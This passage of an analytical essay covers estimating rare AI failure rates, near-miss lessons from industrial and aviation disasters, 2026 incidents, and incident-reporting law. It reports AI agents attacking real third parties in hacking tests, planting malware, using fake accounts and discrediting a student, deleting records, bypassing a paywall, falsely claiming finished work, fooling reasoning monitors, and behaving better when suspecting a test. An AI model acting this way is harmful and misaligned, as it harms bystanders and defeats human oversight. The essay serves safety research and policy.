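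They also found the problem in real prompts when they took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had seen underestimates only about a third of the time, but all their requests for each substance came from one model following one instruction, so the requests were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

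Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures become predictable. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large mock deployment, use the test set to forecast failures in the mock deployment, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast error. A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one trial without safeguards, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers therefore let each score influence training only when doing so would lower that score.

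In the main language-model experiment, the model knows a password and users try to extract it. Prompts optimised to break the model made up 0.32% of the inputs, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not seen in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for ordinary training to lower the risk. Both kinds of training also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the method improved forecasts of a risk that training had nearly eliminated.

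A gentler version, meant to change the model as little as possible, is perhaps a fairer test. On the toxic prompts, it cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts. Earlier attempts on the same prompts had ruined the model's replies. All the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters. The method also needs scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs during training, so it suits a developer who has to make many forecasts of the same kind. A model could also learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked thousands of longer replies from the trained models and found no such leaks.

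### Making a rare failure common

These forecasts need an elicitation probability for every test input. Calculating it for one fixed sentence takes little compute, but "any harmful answer" covers far too many sentences to add up their probabilities. The tester instead has to sample answers and count the harmful ones. If the chance of a harmful answer is one in a million, a million samples will produce about one. Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed by drawing them from a process in which harmful answers are common, then correcting the estimate for the change.

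For example, a fair coin has a one in 1,048,576 chance of landing heads 20 times in a row, and measuring that chance directly would take many millions of attempts. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, about 12% of attempts succeed. Because the biased coin makes success more likely, each success is weighted by the probability of the run under the fair coin divided by its probability under the biased one, which is (0.5/0.9)^20, or about 7.8 in a million. If 122 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the estimate is 0.122 × 0.0000078, or about one in a million.

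Researchers can estimate a language model's rate of rare failures by sampling from an altered copy that misbehaves more often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the copy by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity as it writes, which weakens its tendency to refuse. They sample answers from the copy and have another model judge which are harmful. To estimate how often the original model would produce such answers, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy.

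Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models to show why single answers mislead. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. The ranking of the models also changed, as Llama-3.1-8B complied with fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when they drew few answers per request, but with more when they drew over about 1,000.

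Importance sampling could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Across the tests, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. The comparison is rough for the rarest failures because the reference values came from 10,000 direct samples, in which a 1-in-10,000 failure appears about once.

They also had a model reword each request in 25 ways, without any attempt at trickery. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one abusive request, a model's estimated chance of complying was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with another. A tiny elicitation probability for one input is therefore poor evidence of how the model will answer the next user who wants the same thing. Estimates for many inputs are more useful. Those for 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst cases among the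 other 70% well.

### Rarer failures and more forms of failure

Importance sampling works only if the altered copy fails in the same ways as the original. In the coin example, suppose we want the chance that all 20 tosses match, whether heads or tails, which is twice the chance of 20 heads. The method is still correct on average, because a run of 20 tails would carry an enormous weight. But the heads-biased coin practically never produces such a run, so the estimate comes out at half the true value, and testers can't detect the error from the results. Much of the later work in 2026 deals with some form of this difficulty.

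Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the copy instead of steering it. In each round they draw answers from the copy and adjust its weights to make the failure more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original model. They strengthen the penalty if a few answers start to carry most of the importance weight. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, which needs examples of the bad behaviour to build the copy, iterative unalignment can start without any, provided that the tester can measure something that rises as the failure comes closer.

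Yang and colleagues estimated rates as low as one in a billion, the lowest in this group of papers. They mostly used harmless events, such as a given word appearing in a text of at most 50 tokens, because they could calculate the true probabilities of these another way. The two models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, using 128 samples after training, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Errors were larger on the bigger model. The method saved less computation when the event required three particular words in any order. Counting training, it then reduced computation by at most a factor of 11 compared with direct sampling, and for fairly common events it used more.

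*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) begins with the question of whether extra safety training worked. Its main example pairs a model that occasionally writes insecure code with a version trained to avoid this. Two thousand attempts with each version typically produce no failures, so the tester cannot tell whether the training made any difference. Finding out by counting failures takes a few hundred thousand attempts.

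ALE measures how the training changed the model's token probabilities and pushes them the opposite way, past the untrained version, until failures are common. It then uses about 1,000 judged answers to estimate the failure rate at that point and how quickly the rate falls as the push weakens. It extends that trend back to the trained model to estimate its failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the true rate, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

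Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same answers, and it did well when a failure could take only one form. In one harder programming task, the pushed model produced none of the faulty programs that the real model wrote, and importance sampling underestimated the rate by a factor of about 75. The trend line overestimated it by only 31%. But the trend line also made large errors in other cases, including one estimate that was eight times too low. ALE also works only for failures that the extra training has affected, and the evidence for it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code.

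These methods are hard to compare when each team picks its own tests. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides a common set, built from a billion responses drawn from a small model. Each of its 21 tasks pairs a prompt with one of seven simple behaviours, such as swearing. The billion responses showed how often the behaviour occurred in each task, from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and what the real cases looked like. The researchers did not test iterative unalignment or ALE, but none of the methods they tried both used little compute and produced responses that resembled the real cases. Instructing the model to misbehave took little compute, but the resulting rate estimates levelled off while still wrong by a factor of roughly 20 to 90. Steering, the technique that Angell and colleagues use, failed to make the behaviour common enough in 9 of the 21 tasks.

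The best method fine-tuned the model on real examples of the behaviour, and after about 4 million runs its estimates were off by a factor of three to four on average. Plain counting over the same number of runs would find about 40 cases of a one-in-100,000 behaviour and give its rate to within about 16%. The poor methods mostly underestimated the rate, because their samples missed the rare cases.

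Another approach divides a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. If one input in ten passes a first threshold of danger, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, five steps reach a probability of one in 100,000. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate that this takes about 100,000 runs, compared with 10 million for direct sampling. For an event ten times rarer, the method needs one more step, while direct sampling needs ten times as many runs. The tester needs a score for how close an input is to causing a failure, which Wang and colleagues take from the internal activity of a safety model. They used the method to estimate how often attacks succeed across a population of users in which at least one in 1,000 is an attacker. Their average error was 2.6%, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

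### The distance to one in a trillion

The made-up developer's catastrophe has a rate of one in a trillion per task. The estimates with known answers stop well short of that:

| Work | Behaviour | Lowest rate checked | Multiple of one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers to a request | about 1 in 10,000 | 100 million |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Insecure code | about 1 in 100,000 | 10 million |
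| Xun and colleagues | Simple patterns in text | about 1 in 100,000 | 10 million |
| Yang and colleagues | Particular words in a short text | 1 in a billion | 1,000 |

The gap is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because these rates are for a single input, while the developer's is an average over all its tasks. A rate of one in a trillion could come from one input in a million that has a one-in-a-million elicitation probability. A tester could try to estimate the elicitation probability by importance sampling and forecast the frequency of such inputs by extrapolation, though the errors of the two steps would compound. Angell and colleagues propose this combination because their method supplies the probabilities that Jones and colleagues had to approximate with fixed sentences.

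Nobody could check the result by counting failures. Yang and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in a billion to within 10% takes about 100 billion direct runs. A rate of one in a trillion would take 100 trillion runs, or 10,000 years of the developer's usage.

Even a rough estimate of the failure rate would be useful. If the developer knew its rate to within a factor of ten either way, it could put its expected harm between $2 billion and $200 billion a year. A record of three years without a failure would not, alone, rule out expected harm of $2 trillion a year.

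All these methods require somebody to name the behaviour in advance, and that behaviour is usually only one step towards a catastrophe. A model that gives dangerous instructions once in a billion requests causes a disaster less often than that, because somebody also has to follow them successfully. Sampling from the model cannot show how often that would happen.

A judge then has to recognise the behaviour. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million, direct sampling at a true rate of one in a trillion produces a million false alarms for each real failure. Importance sampling does not remove the problem, because the original model favours harmless answers, so a false alarm can carry a large weight. Angell and colleagues note that the judge could also miss harmful behaviour from a sufficiently capable misaligned system.

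The estimate also holds only for the kind of inputs the tester sampled. Small differences between test inputs and real ones matter more as a deployment grows. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two sets of inputs are nearly identical by standard statistical measures, their worst cases can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough. Most of the experiments also used short, single replies. An agent that works for hours produces far more tokens, and each token multiplies the importance weight by another ratio, so the weights can become extremely uneven.

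### Running the estimates and publishing them

Most of these techniques require the model's weights or its full token probabilities. For a closed commercial model, only the developer, or an auditor with the developer's permission, can run them.

Developers have some reason to estimate these rates for their own purposes. A team that has done safety training will want to know whether it worked, which is the question ALE addresses. Forecasts can also direct the search for failures. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attacks. The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made a large difference. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. One deterrent is that importance sampling provokes the failure many times. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that this may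 be dangerous even in a test, so a developer would need to isolate any agent it tested this way.

Reichherzer and colleagues observe that frontier safety evaluations in practice sample answers and count the failures, and they give examples from published reports. In OpenAI's report on its o1 model, a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of answers to 100,000 artificial prompts. In the report on GPT-6 Astra, 0.0% of samples contained attempts to get around an automatic review. A study of training against scheming found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that puts the rate below about one in 930, which would still allow more than 10 million cases in a year of 10 billion tasks.

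A company that replaced its zero with an estimate of one in 10 million would probably look worse than a rival that still reported 0.0%, even if the rival found no failures only because its test was small. Outsiders could compare the two figures only if both companies tested the same behaviours with the same inputs and judge. The company would therefore need someone outside who asked for the estimate and knew how to interpret it, such as a regulator that required publication, a large customer that made it a condition of purchase, or an insurer that needed a rate to set a premium.

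## Whether small failures warn of large ones

Usage data can't include a catastrophe that has never happened, but it may show the causes of one. One of Sheahan's ChatGPT users lost the contents of a spreadsheet because the model wrote destructive code without asking what the user meant. Suppose the same habit would one day lead an agent with wider permissions to erase a hospital's records. A developer that trained the habit away after complaints about spreadsheets would also protect the hospital. Premise 3 would still be true of the disaster itself, but it would lend the argument little support.

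### The accident pyramid

Since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers insurance company published *Industrial Accident Prevention*, factory safety managers have acted on the theory that small accidents warn of large ones. Heinrich estimated from accident records that out of 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor one and one causes a major one. Safety managers draw these numbers as a pyramid with the major injury at the top. If accidents at every level have the same causes, a company can find those causes in the many injury-free accidents at the bottom, and removing them should reduce major injuries in proportion.

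The evidence for a fixed proportion is poor. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody can check the 1931 figures, because Heinrich's records are not available. He also cited American workers' compensation claims from 1999 to 2003, when the frequency of claims under $2,000 fell by 34% but the frequency of claims over $50,000 fell by only 7%. If the proportion were fixed, both should have fallen at about the same rate.

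Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, found that large US carriers with more minor accidents and incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger deaths. This may be because careful airlines report more of their minor problems.

Heinrich's 330 accidents were all of the same kind, but his followers often left out that condition. If a hundred people trip on one stair, that is good evidence that somebody will eventually break their neck there, but it is no evidence about whether the boiler is safe.

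### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid spilled into an old disposal system that vented straight into the air. The liquid erupted from the system's stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's very low injury rate had misled BP about the danger. BP also appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had made real progress on personal safety, which covers falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, but had mistaken this for evidence that its process safety was acceptable. Process safety means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside the equipment, and a refinery where few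 workers fall or cut themselves can still have broken gauges.

The Board found that there had been eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack before the explosion, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. BP had not investigated these events, and any that injured nobody would not have raised its injury rate.

Suppose a refinery has 1,000 slips and cuts a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a disaster, and ten vapour releases, each with a one-in-100 chance. The expected number of disasters a year is 0.001 from the slips and cuts and 0.1 from the releases. The company would reduce its recorded incidents by 99% if it prevented all the slips and cuts, but it would reduce its risk of disaster by only 1%.

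A developer that judges its safety by average ratings, or by how often its model invents facts, may be repeating BP's mistake before the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, when the company used worker injury rates to judge the risk of a major accident. ChatGPT's flattery is probably weak evidence of whether an agent would break into a hospital's network. An agent deleting database rows without a backup seems closer to the vapour releases that preceded the explosion, because the same act with wider permissions could cause a disaster.

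### Collecting and using near misses

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 so that such warnings reach everybody. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the report. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA has collected more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, they can't provide a reliable failure rate, but they do reveal hazards that nobody had thought to list.

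Analysts in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which began in 1979, study near misses at nuclear plants and calculate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail, given what had already gone wrong. An event counts as a precursor if the resulting probability of damage to the reactor core was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining, which held the pressure. The Commission put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

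Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of how often to expect a real accident, without waiting for one. The made-up developer, whose catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any year, could do the same. Suppose every catastrophe has to get past one last safeguard, such as a person who approves large transactions, and this safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 potential catastrophes that reach it. The developer should then have about ten near misses a year. After three years it should have about 30, enough to estimate its catastrophe rate to within roughly 20%.

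If a thorough search found no near misses in three years, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one near miss a year. Assuming one catastrophe for every 1,000 near misses, the limit for catastrophes would be one in 1,000 years. The absence of catastrophes over the same three years would, on its own, only give a limit of one catastrophe a year.

Ten near misses among 10 billion tasks are hard to find, but much easier to find than a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A monitor that wrongly flagged one task in a million would produce 10,000 false alarms a year, which a team of people could check.

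The estimate assumes that every catastrophe would have to get past the safeguard the developer is watching, and that someone knows how often that safeguard fails. If it actually stops only 19 out of 20 potential catastrophes, ten near misses a year imply a catastrophe about every two years.

### Near misses mistaken for successes

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Engineers had found O-rings damaged by hot gas on earlier flights, starting in 1981. The design did not allow for this damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to regard the damage as acceptable.

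The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, described NASA's reasoning in an appendix to the commission's report. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it with a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was meant to carry. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

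Feynman also asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. Working engineers gave figures of around one in 100, and managers gave figures as low as one in 100,000. He noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 safe flights before Challenger's last could hardly settle the dispute, because the chance of such a run was 79% at the engineers' rate and almost 100% at the managers'. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

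Damage to the O-rings on earlier space shuttle flights revealed much more about the risk of disaster than the flights' safe landings did. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers who worried about the cold argued mainly from the flights with damaged rings. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley also included the flights without damage, nearly all of which were in warmer weather. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at the launch temperature of 31 °F (about −1 °C).

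Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people misread near misses in general. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same risky decisions in every version of the story, but the outcome differed. Participants rated the manager whose mission survived by luck about as highly as one whose mission simply succeeded, and well above one whose mission failed.

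In another experiment, participants controlled a Mars rover and learned that a severe sandstorm was almost certain and had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Some of them also learned that the rover had driven through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of these participants drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups knew the 40% figure, so the earlier luck should have made little difference.

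Dillon and Tinsley later found, in work with Matthew Cronin, that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss drew attention to how close the disaster had come, and less cautious when it showed only that the disaster had not happened.

### The test incidents of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own near miss in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, asking AI agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

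In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how the model then set out to plant malware in a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, because one machine on the simulated network occasionally contacted the site and might download the project. The project belonged to a real developer unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and used fake identities to press for its acceptance.

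SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned the project's maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent responded by using another account to try to discredit him. The maintainer refused the code, and the agent was still applying pressure when it used up its token allowance. AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

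Anthropic had already had worse incidents in its own tests. It has described four in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

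Milder incidents were common in 2026. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, described cases of Claude submitting real web forms and working around site restrictions, after which Anthropic cut off live web access for internal evaluations. In October, Curi and Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* that Claude had obtained aggregate vote counts that the state of Georgia normally charges for. Anthropic's staff were using Claude for a statistics project and had not asked it to get around the paywall. Claude did not reach the voter registration system or change any records.

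### How much usage data would have shown

Ratings, complaints and customers' conversations would probably have revealed none of the serious intrusions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. In the notation of f(x) and q(x), the elicitation probability for this exercise was therefore about 21%. The frequency of such inputs in ordinary use is close to zero, since few customers remove an agent's filters and then tell it to break into a network. For this reason, Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and it says its production safeguards would add protection. That may be right, but it would no longer be reassuring if customers began giving agents similar jobs.

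Customers had some opportunity to discover the problem. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 without its general product's filters through an invitation-only programme for defensive security work. AISI still saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

Logs can contain a serious failure for months before anybody finds it. AISI discovered its incident three days after the behaviour began, when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Nobody had set up monitoring of the exercise itself. Anthropic found three of its intrusions by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, but missed a fourth, from January, because the search had overlooked some transcripts of tests with internet access. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts from tests,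 training and other internal work. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

A model's justifications for its behaviour can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the intrusions. The live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

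Use by a developer's own staff, where the Georgia episode occurred, has a better record. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, appeared only in monitored internal use, after the model had passed a 24-hour review. It concludes that developers should rely more on staged release and live monitoring. This is a fair argument for usage data from a small, closely watched group, but it is weaker for failures so severe that the first internal one would be a disaster.

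### Whether today's misbehaviour predicts worse

Anthropic's investigation gives some support to the pyramid in its original form, which related accidents of the same kind. Anthropic traced the intrusions to two faults it had already reported in milder forms. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Claude Fable 5, for instance, had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. The other was recklessness, as when Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials. Anthropic says the intrusions were more severe than anything it had reported before but were not a new kind of failure.

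Even so, the milder cases had not led Anthropic to expect the severe ones. Its checks before release had found no sign of misalignment this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that couldn't be solved within the rules and that contained signs of both simulation and reality. The small failures showed what kind of failure might occur, but not how far a model would go in a long task with no permitted way to finish it.

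The first interpretations of these events also resemble those in the shuttle programme. In July, Anthropic called its intrusions closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that biased reasoning had produced this belief, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

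*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that everyday conversations reveal what an agent will do. Researchers at AISI reconstructed the worst run in a simulation, starting when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work, and the researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was live. With all 16, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every sample when left to continue the task. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

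Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. A developer who looked only at those answers, which resemble ordinary chat, would have concluded that the models recognized the danger and would avoid it.

### Whether removing visible faults removes hidden ones

Some evidence suggests that a fix can work beyond the cases that prompted it. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its models, and that more alignment training reduced it on a test kept out of that training. In a recreation of the intrusions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If a fault comes from a general tendency, a developer may be able to reduce it across all situations at once.

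But a model can also stop misbehaving only when someone is watching. Opus 5.5, an even newer model, made no attacks in the AISI comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from the model recognising more often that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it was so aware of the simulation that they could not trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected a test.

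Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* sets out the more pessimistic view. It draws on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which often stopped early on difficult tasks and presented the work as finished. One attempted fix let an agent stop only after it had written a set sentence saying it had completed a checklist, but the agent sometimes wrote the sentence without doing the work.

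Redwood expects commercial pressure to remove much of the misbehaviour that customers notice. It gives a 70% chance that the problems it describes will shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks. But it thinks similar misbehaviour will very likely persist on tasks where even experts struggle to check the result.

It also describes how selecting models could make matters worse. Suppose training accidentally rewards cheating, and a developer tries several training methods and keeps whichever model behaves best in use. One method may produce a model that doesn't cheat, while another produces a model that cheats in training but behaves well with customers. Both look good in usage data, so the developer can't tell which it has kept. The second type would include a scheming model, one that behaves well for now to gain power later. Redwood does not think the faults it saw were deliberate sabotage,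 and it says other types of model could fit the same pattern.

A lower rate of misbehaviour does not guarantee lower risk, because more capable models can do more damage. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* quotes Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, which called the model the company's best-aligned to date but put its overall risk above that of earlier models. If a fault becomes ten times rarer but each instance does 100 times as much harm, expected harm rises tenfold while complaints fall.

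So the objection weakens premise 3 somewhat. When a visible fault and a possible catastrophe share a mechanism, fixing the fault can reduce the risk of the catastrophe, and the two faults behind the 2026 intrusions were visible in advance. But a developer can't determine from usage data whether a fix removed the mechanism or only its visible effects. To find out, the developer has to test the model in situations that customers have not yet created.

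### Who must report a near miss

American nuclear plants must report many kinds of near miss to their regulator, while AI developers have narrower reporting duties that mostly begin after someone has been harmed.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | "critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
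| New York, RAISE Act | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | largely the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act | in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "serious incidents" that have led to specified harms | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice |

California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. This rule applies even if nobody is hurt, so the law covers one type of near miss. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic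 risks they see in their internal use of models.

New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition, which included a model acting on its own in a way that gave evidence of increased danger. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

The EU requires developers to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. A serious incident is one that has led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, mentions near-miss data as something to include in these reports, but a near miss alone doesn't trigger one.

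The attack on the GitHub project would probably not have triggered any of these duties. It injured nobody, and Mythos 5 was deceiving a software maintainer, not Anthropic. The intrusions in Anthropic's own tests would probably also fall outside California's list, but Opus 4.7's bulk download of user data might count in the EU if it broke data-protection law there.

The public knows about these events largely because AISI and Anthropic chose to publish them. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for such disclosures, with criteria for what to report and when. It has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate its four intrusions. Pilots who report their mistakes to NASA usually escape a penalty, and their names are kept out of the report. An AI developer that publishes a near miss has neither protection, and some legal scholars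 want courts to award extra damages for near misses.

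## Reputation as a deterrent to rare disasters

An AI developer risks its reputation when it publishes a near miss. Reputation also gives it a reason to prevent disasters, because customers may leave a company that causes one. This incentive doesn't require new laws, so it is an obvious candidate for the one missing in premise 4.

Suppose a precaution costs c a year and lowers the yearly chance of disaster by d, and a disaster would cost the company V in lost business. The company has a financial incentive to take the precaution if c is less than d × V.

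The made-up developer has a 1% chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe each year and is worth $500 billion. A precaution that halved the chance would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the developer 30% of its value, making V $150 billion. Union Carbide's shareholders lost about that percentage in the month after gas from its plant at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, according to research summarised in *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* (Laguna and Capelle-Blancard, 2010). The precaution would then be worth $750 million a year to the developer. If it cost $1 billion a year, the developer would turn it down, although everyone else would gain ten times that amount.

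Even this calculation is generous about how well reputation deters, because it assumes that customers would notice the failure, blame the right company and be able to leave. It also assumes that the company foresees this reaction and that the people who run it expect to still be there when it happens.

### Before the first disaster

Customers learn from experience, so a restaurant that poisons one diner in fifty soon loses its regulars. They can't learn this way about a disaster that has never happened. Three years without a disaster hardly help a customer tell a risky AI developer from a safe one, so the careful developer can't charge more for its care. Airlines have a similar difficulty. The economist Ian Savage calls safety arguably the most important quality of commercial aviation, but observes that airlines rarely compete on it openly.

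Blame is likely to be contested. An AI agent that wrecks a payment system may run on one company's model, inside another company's product, with permissions that a third company granted. If somebody uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen, investigators may never learn which chatbot it was. Most of the pathogen's victims also wouldn't be customers of the chatbot's maker, so they couldn't punish it by canceling a subscription.

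A company needs a rough estimate of d to foresee the loss. Usage data can't provide one, and the best methods for estimating rare failures have not been tested at rates anywhere near one in a trillion. Managers who have an estimate may still expect the disaster to happen after they leave. If the risk is 1% a year, an executive who stays for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before it happens.

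A company in financial trouble cares even less about the distant future. When volcanic ash closed European airspace, Marginal Revolution's *Do airlines favor socially optimal flight resumption times?* (2010) pointed out that enough days without flying would put an airline out of business, so airlines would want to resume flights sooner than was socially optimal. An AI start-up that will run out of money unless it releases its model this quarter has much the same incentive to release it too early.

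### What accidents cost shareholders

Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs after a crash, but not the business it loses when passengers stay away. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found that crashes had little or no effect on demand before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and they found weak signs of an effect afterward. Shareholders lost money, but very little compared with the social cost of a crash. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give the average loss in share value as $4.5 million, and the temporary loss of demand as about $40 million for an average jet airline. If a crash kills 100 people and each life is valued at $2 million, the shareholders' loss is about 2% of the value of the lives lost.

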